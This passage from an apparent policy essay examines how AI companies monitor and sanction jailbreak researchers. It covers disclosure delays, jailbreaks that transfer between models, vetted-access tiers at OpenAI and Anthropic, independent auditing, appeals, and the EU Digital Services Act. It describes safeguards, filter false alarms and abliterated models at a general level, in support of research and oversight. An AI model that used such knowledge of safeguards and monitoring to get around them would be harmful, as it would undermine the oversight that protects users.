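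A waiting period before publication works best when the company can use it to repair the flaw. Software makers can often do that in 90 days. An AI company may block the exact prompt a researcher sent but remain exposed to similar ones, so the weakness may still be there when she publishes. Waiting helps even less with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that a jailbreak written for one language model can often be reused against many others. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company and waits 90 days may therefore publish an attack that works on the models of several companies she never notified. Eight of the 12 reporting systems in the 2026 survey coordinate with other organizations. The researchers who ran the survey have worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to build a form that lets a researcher send one report to several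 developers at once.

Researchers can reduce the remaining danger by publishing overall results without the prompts, as Mohammedalamen and colleagues did. This makes the result harder for other scientists to check, but withholding the prompts is usually still worthwhile when nobody knows how to fix the flaw. A company could reduce this problem by letting a few independent researchers repeat the test under the same safe harbor.

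## Can vetted access or better-designed monitoring do the same job?

Vetted access lets applicants approved by a company use or test a model with fewer restrictions. By late 2026, it was a reasonable solution for people who defend computer systems and could prove who they were. It does much less for people who want to test a company's own safeguards, because approval switches some of them off without permitting attacks on the rest. They would probably gain more from clear notices, quick appeals and published figures on bans. European law already requires some of these from sites that host models.

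### OpenAI's programs

Outsiders can apply to join OpenAI's red-teaming network, but the company commissions the tests and decides which members do them. Johnson reports that some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. A member who suspects that a model's safeguards fail in Swahili may not be assigned to test them.

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers API credits but no special permission. People at universities, research organizations and nonprofits can get up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, according to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. They can spend the credits only on models that are already public. In the *Researcher Access Program application*, applicants give their research question and explain how they plan to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI especially wants to support researchers with little money or institutional backing.

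Security work has its own program, Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware or responding to a break-in, while Daybreak Red also covers authorized attacks and vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which reduces refusals on some models. OpenAI keeps the standard filters on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for anyone without Red. Independent researchers who need fewer refusals therefore work with older models than large security firms do.

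### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. The filters make little difference to much other work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. It attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered.

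Security teams apply for access through a program that has had three tiers since October, as described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The lowest tier also lets independent researchers use Mythos for defensive work, although the November announcement mentions only organizations.

| Tier | Who may apply | What applicants must show | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | Identity and planned work; individuals also need a physical security key | Defensive work on some models |
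| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Details of the organization and its planned work | Authorized attacks, newer models and a specialized security model |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID, perhaps a live selfie, and planned work; organizations add their registration details | Defensive work, including with Mythos |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of experience, and staff background checks | Authorized attacks and the tools for them |
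| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems; the US government takes part in the review | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids |

Both companies can take this access away. Anthropic may withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Individuals lose Daybreak Blue if they stop meeting OpenAI's account security rules, for example by removing their security key. OpenAI does not let its support staff override a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind the result.

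OpenAI and Anthropic have separate access arrangements for biology. OpenAI says it offers relaxed filters only to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, which request an application through their account representative. In August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its less capable Opus models while it built an access program with the US government. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos.

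### Checking people instead of prompts

According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI argues that access to hacking tools should depend on who is using them, how they use them and what evidence there is that the user can be trusted. The best argument for vetted access is that a passport or a record of publicly credited discoveries is much harder to fake than a claim of permission in a prompt.

The invented company from earlier sections shows how much vetted access could help. Its filter flagged 1,200 red teamers and attackers, of whom only a quarter were red teamers. Among registered users, 270 of the 288 flagged, or about 94 percent, would be red teamers. The filter would classify prompts no more accurately than before, so the improvement depends entirely on few attackers getting through registration. That is why the companies ask for IDs and security keys.

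Approval can take less than a day. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher reports that Claude blocked their work one morning and Anthropic's program approved them that afternoon. This is a single account by someone the program accepted, so it doesn't show how often legitimate applicants fail to get approval.

Deeper access can also produce better tests. Anthropic found that government red teamers in the United States and Britain worked more effectively when they had it. But those testers worked for public agencies that had agreements with the company, so their results are a poor guide to how well deeper access would work for people the company doesn't know.

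Approved users are still monitored, and in some ways the company learns more about them than about other customers. Anthropic's security program requires data retention, although customers who already have an exemption can keep that exemption for internal use. Retention protects against a stolen account or a dishonest employee, but it won't reassure a researcher who avoids a company's models because she doesn't want the company to store her private test questions.

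### Permission to use a model or to attack it

Daybreak covers work on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. A security firm can use it to check a client's server, but the client can't authorize an attack on OpenAI's model. Anthropic's program relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards, and the rest of its usage policy still applies. Neither program would protect the researcher described in the previous section, who plans to send a chatbot 600 jailbreaks.

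Switching off the filters can defeat the purpose of a researcher who wants to measure how often a safeguard fails, because she needs it switched on. She also needs some assurance that she won't lose her account for attacking it, which a technical safe harbor promises but these access programs don't.

Other evaluators need the filters off, such as those who couldn't measure Fable 5's abilities. Vetted access could let them measure its hacking ability. It would help less with research on how to build AI models, because Anthropic's two verification programs cover cybersecurity and life sciences. In June, Lambert wrote that Anthropic should have set up a program to give academics, nonprofit researchers and others access without the safeguards.

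Anthropic has also begun to give defenders the results of Mythos's work without giving them the model. One product scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company explains that it considers this safer because the user can't steer the model toward an attack. A hospital that needs a repair loses little, but a red teamer can't use the product because her job requires choosing the prompts.

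OpenAI's red-teaming network involves testing the models themselves, as does a special access program that Anthropic has run "in select cases" since 2022, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Both companies choose their testers. They have good reasons to choose carefully, but they can also leave out the people most likely to embarrass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that they can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

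### Small teams, foreign teams and emergencies

A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with one strong credential, such as a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Two talented graduates who started a company last month and have no such credential would not qualify. Anthropic needs requirements beyond company registration because criminals can register companies too.

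Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. After the June order against Anthropic, foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 than the first American organizations did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Still, access has grown since April, when only about 40 organizations were getting Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

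Approval can also take too long in an emergency. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. The July break-in at Hugging Face lasted about four days. A company that applied when such an attack began could spend half of it waiting for a decision on Defense Access, the lowest tier, so defenders should apply before they need access.

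Even approved users can lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI found a technical problem in its identity checks and removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue. OpenAI apologized, but those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

### Independent auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, would have outside experts check a company's claims about safety and security using its internal records, details of how it trained its models, and interviews with staff. An ordinary red teamer, who sees only a chatbot's answers, can show that a safeguard fails but can't find out whether managers already knew.

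The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier AI in general meet the first level and that the leading developers soon meet the second.

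To keep companies from choosing friendly auditors, the proposal calls for standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as a US oversight board supervises the accountants of public companies. This addresses the problem of handpicked critics better than either company's access program. But an auditor paid by the company would still have a reason to please it, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors.

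Auditing wouldn't replace independent testers. A few accredited firms are unlikely to think of everything that thousands of outsiders might try, and the proposal includes safe harbors for good-faith research alongside audits. The proposal's list of risks for auditors to examine doesn't include mistaken bans, but an auditor with access to account records could check for them by randomly sampling closed accounts and counting how many belonged to researchers. Outsiders can't do this, and a company might not want to publish the result.

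### Changing the monitoring itself

Companies and hosts could also change how they monitor, and each possible change acts on a different step between monitoring and deterrence.

More precise filters misclassify fewer requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology. The percentage alone doesn't show how many of the lifted blocks were mistakes, or whether any attackers benefited.

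When restrictions are visible, the sanction remains, but researchers can tell when it applies. After Anthropic stopped hiding its limits on AI research, Lambert wrote that it was now simple enough to test Fable in his work and know whether he was restricted. However, making the limits visible requires the company to build a sturdier safeguard.

Explaining the reasons for a suspension changes what researchers expect. If a company tells a researcher that it suspended her for sending 200 requests about malware, she and her colleagues can register the next study or run it on an open-weight model. If it tells her only that she broke the rules, they may avoid the whole subject. A very detailed explanation would also help attackers, but a company can reduce that risk by naming the rule and the kind of activity without revealing which words triggered the filter.

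Letting researchers appeal to a human reduces the loss from a mistaken sanction. In the first section's invented example, a researcher gave up a study worth $8,000 because she saw a 16 percent chance of a ban that would cost her $80,000. Suppose an appeal would quickly restore three out of four closed accounts, and a temporary closure would cost her $10,000. Her expected loss falls from $12,800 to $4,400, so she runs the study even though a ban is just as likely.

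Anthropic offers approved security users a limited way to appeal. In September, before the current tiers existed, it told a new member of its program to use a form to contest mistaken blocks and promised that its team would review the specific block (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). The form helps someone whose work keeps getting blocked, but Anthropic doesn't promise that using it will restore a closed account.

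Published counts of bans and reversals would let a red teamer estimate her risk of losing her account instead of guessing. If a company reported that it had closed the accounts of 8 out of 400 registered red teamers, she could put her risk at 2 percent and go ahead. The company would have to count researchers separately, because she could learn almost nothing about her own risk from a total for all customers. If the true figure were 30 percent, publishing it would deter more people, but their worry would be justified.

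A host can gate downloads of an abliterated model, requiring visitors to identify themselves first, instead of deleting it. This milder sanction keeps the maker's work online and lets other scientists check it. But even if the host verifies who they are, an approved user can post a copy elsewhere. Gating may also shift some of the deterrence from the person who uploads the model to those who want to download it. A student may hesitate to put her name on a list of people who asked for an uncensored model, much as some Wikipedia readers seem to have avoided articles on terrorism.

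### What the Digital Services Act requires of hosts

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires many websites to provide notices and appeals and to publish figures. It has applied in full since February 2024 and protects users in the EU wherever the website is based. The Act defines a host as a service that stores information at a user's request, and an online platform as a host that also spreads that information to the public. Hugging Face and GitHub appear to fit both definitions, which apply whether a file contains a video or a model.

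A host that removes a file or suspends an account over illegal or forbidden content must normally send the user its reasons. These must include the facts it relied on, the rule the content broke, why the content broke it, and any use of automated tools. If the publisher of the altered GLM-5.3 model that Hugging Face removed in October is in the EU, Hugging Face owed the publisher an explanation, though it gave none to a reporter who asked.

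Online platforms must also give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and they can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision isn't binding. Every year, platforms must publish figures, including how many decisions they reversed after complaints. They must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database, where other researchers could learn from them. Small companies are exempt from these additional duties, but Hugging Face is unlikely to qualify, particularly as part of Nvidia.

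The Act regulates how a host enforces its rules more than what the rules forbid. A host must enforce them proportionately and with regard for users' fundamental rights, but it doesn't have to write an exception for security research like GitHub's. Hugging Face also reserves the right to "moderate other types of Content" as machine learning develops, beyond the categories it lists. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* notes that this clause sets no criteria or notice requirements, and suggests it may need checking against the Act. If Hugging Face removed a model under the clause, it would still have to explain what was wrong with the model, but a researcher couldn't have predicted the removal from the policy.

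The Act fits chatbots less well. Normally only the customer and the company can see the prompts she sends to ChatGPT, so this part of the service doesn't look like an online platform. The duty to hear appeals therefore probably doesn't cover a ban for jailbreaking. A company that saves her conversations might still count as a host and have to tell her why it closed her account, but that reading of the law is less certain.

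Because the Act protects only users in the EU, it could help show whether giving reasons and allowing appeals reduces deterrence. An investigator could take researchers whose models a host had removed and compare how often those inside and outside the EU uploaded similar work again. If this became more common in the EU after February 2024 but not elsewhere, the new duties would be a likely cause. The comparison would fail if hosts had started sending the same explanations to everyone, so the investigator would first have to check what each group received.
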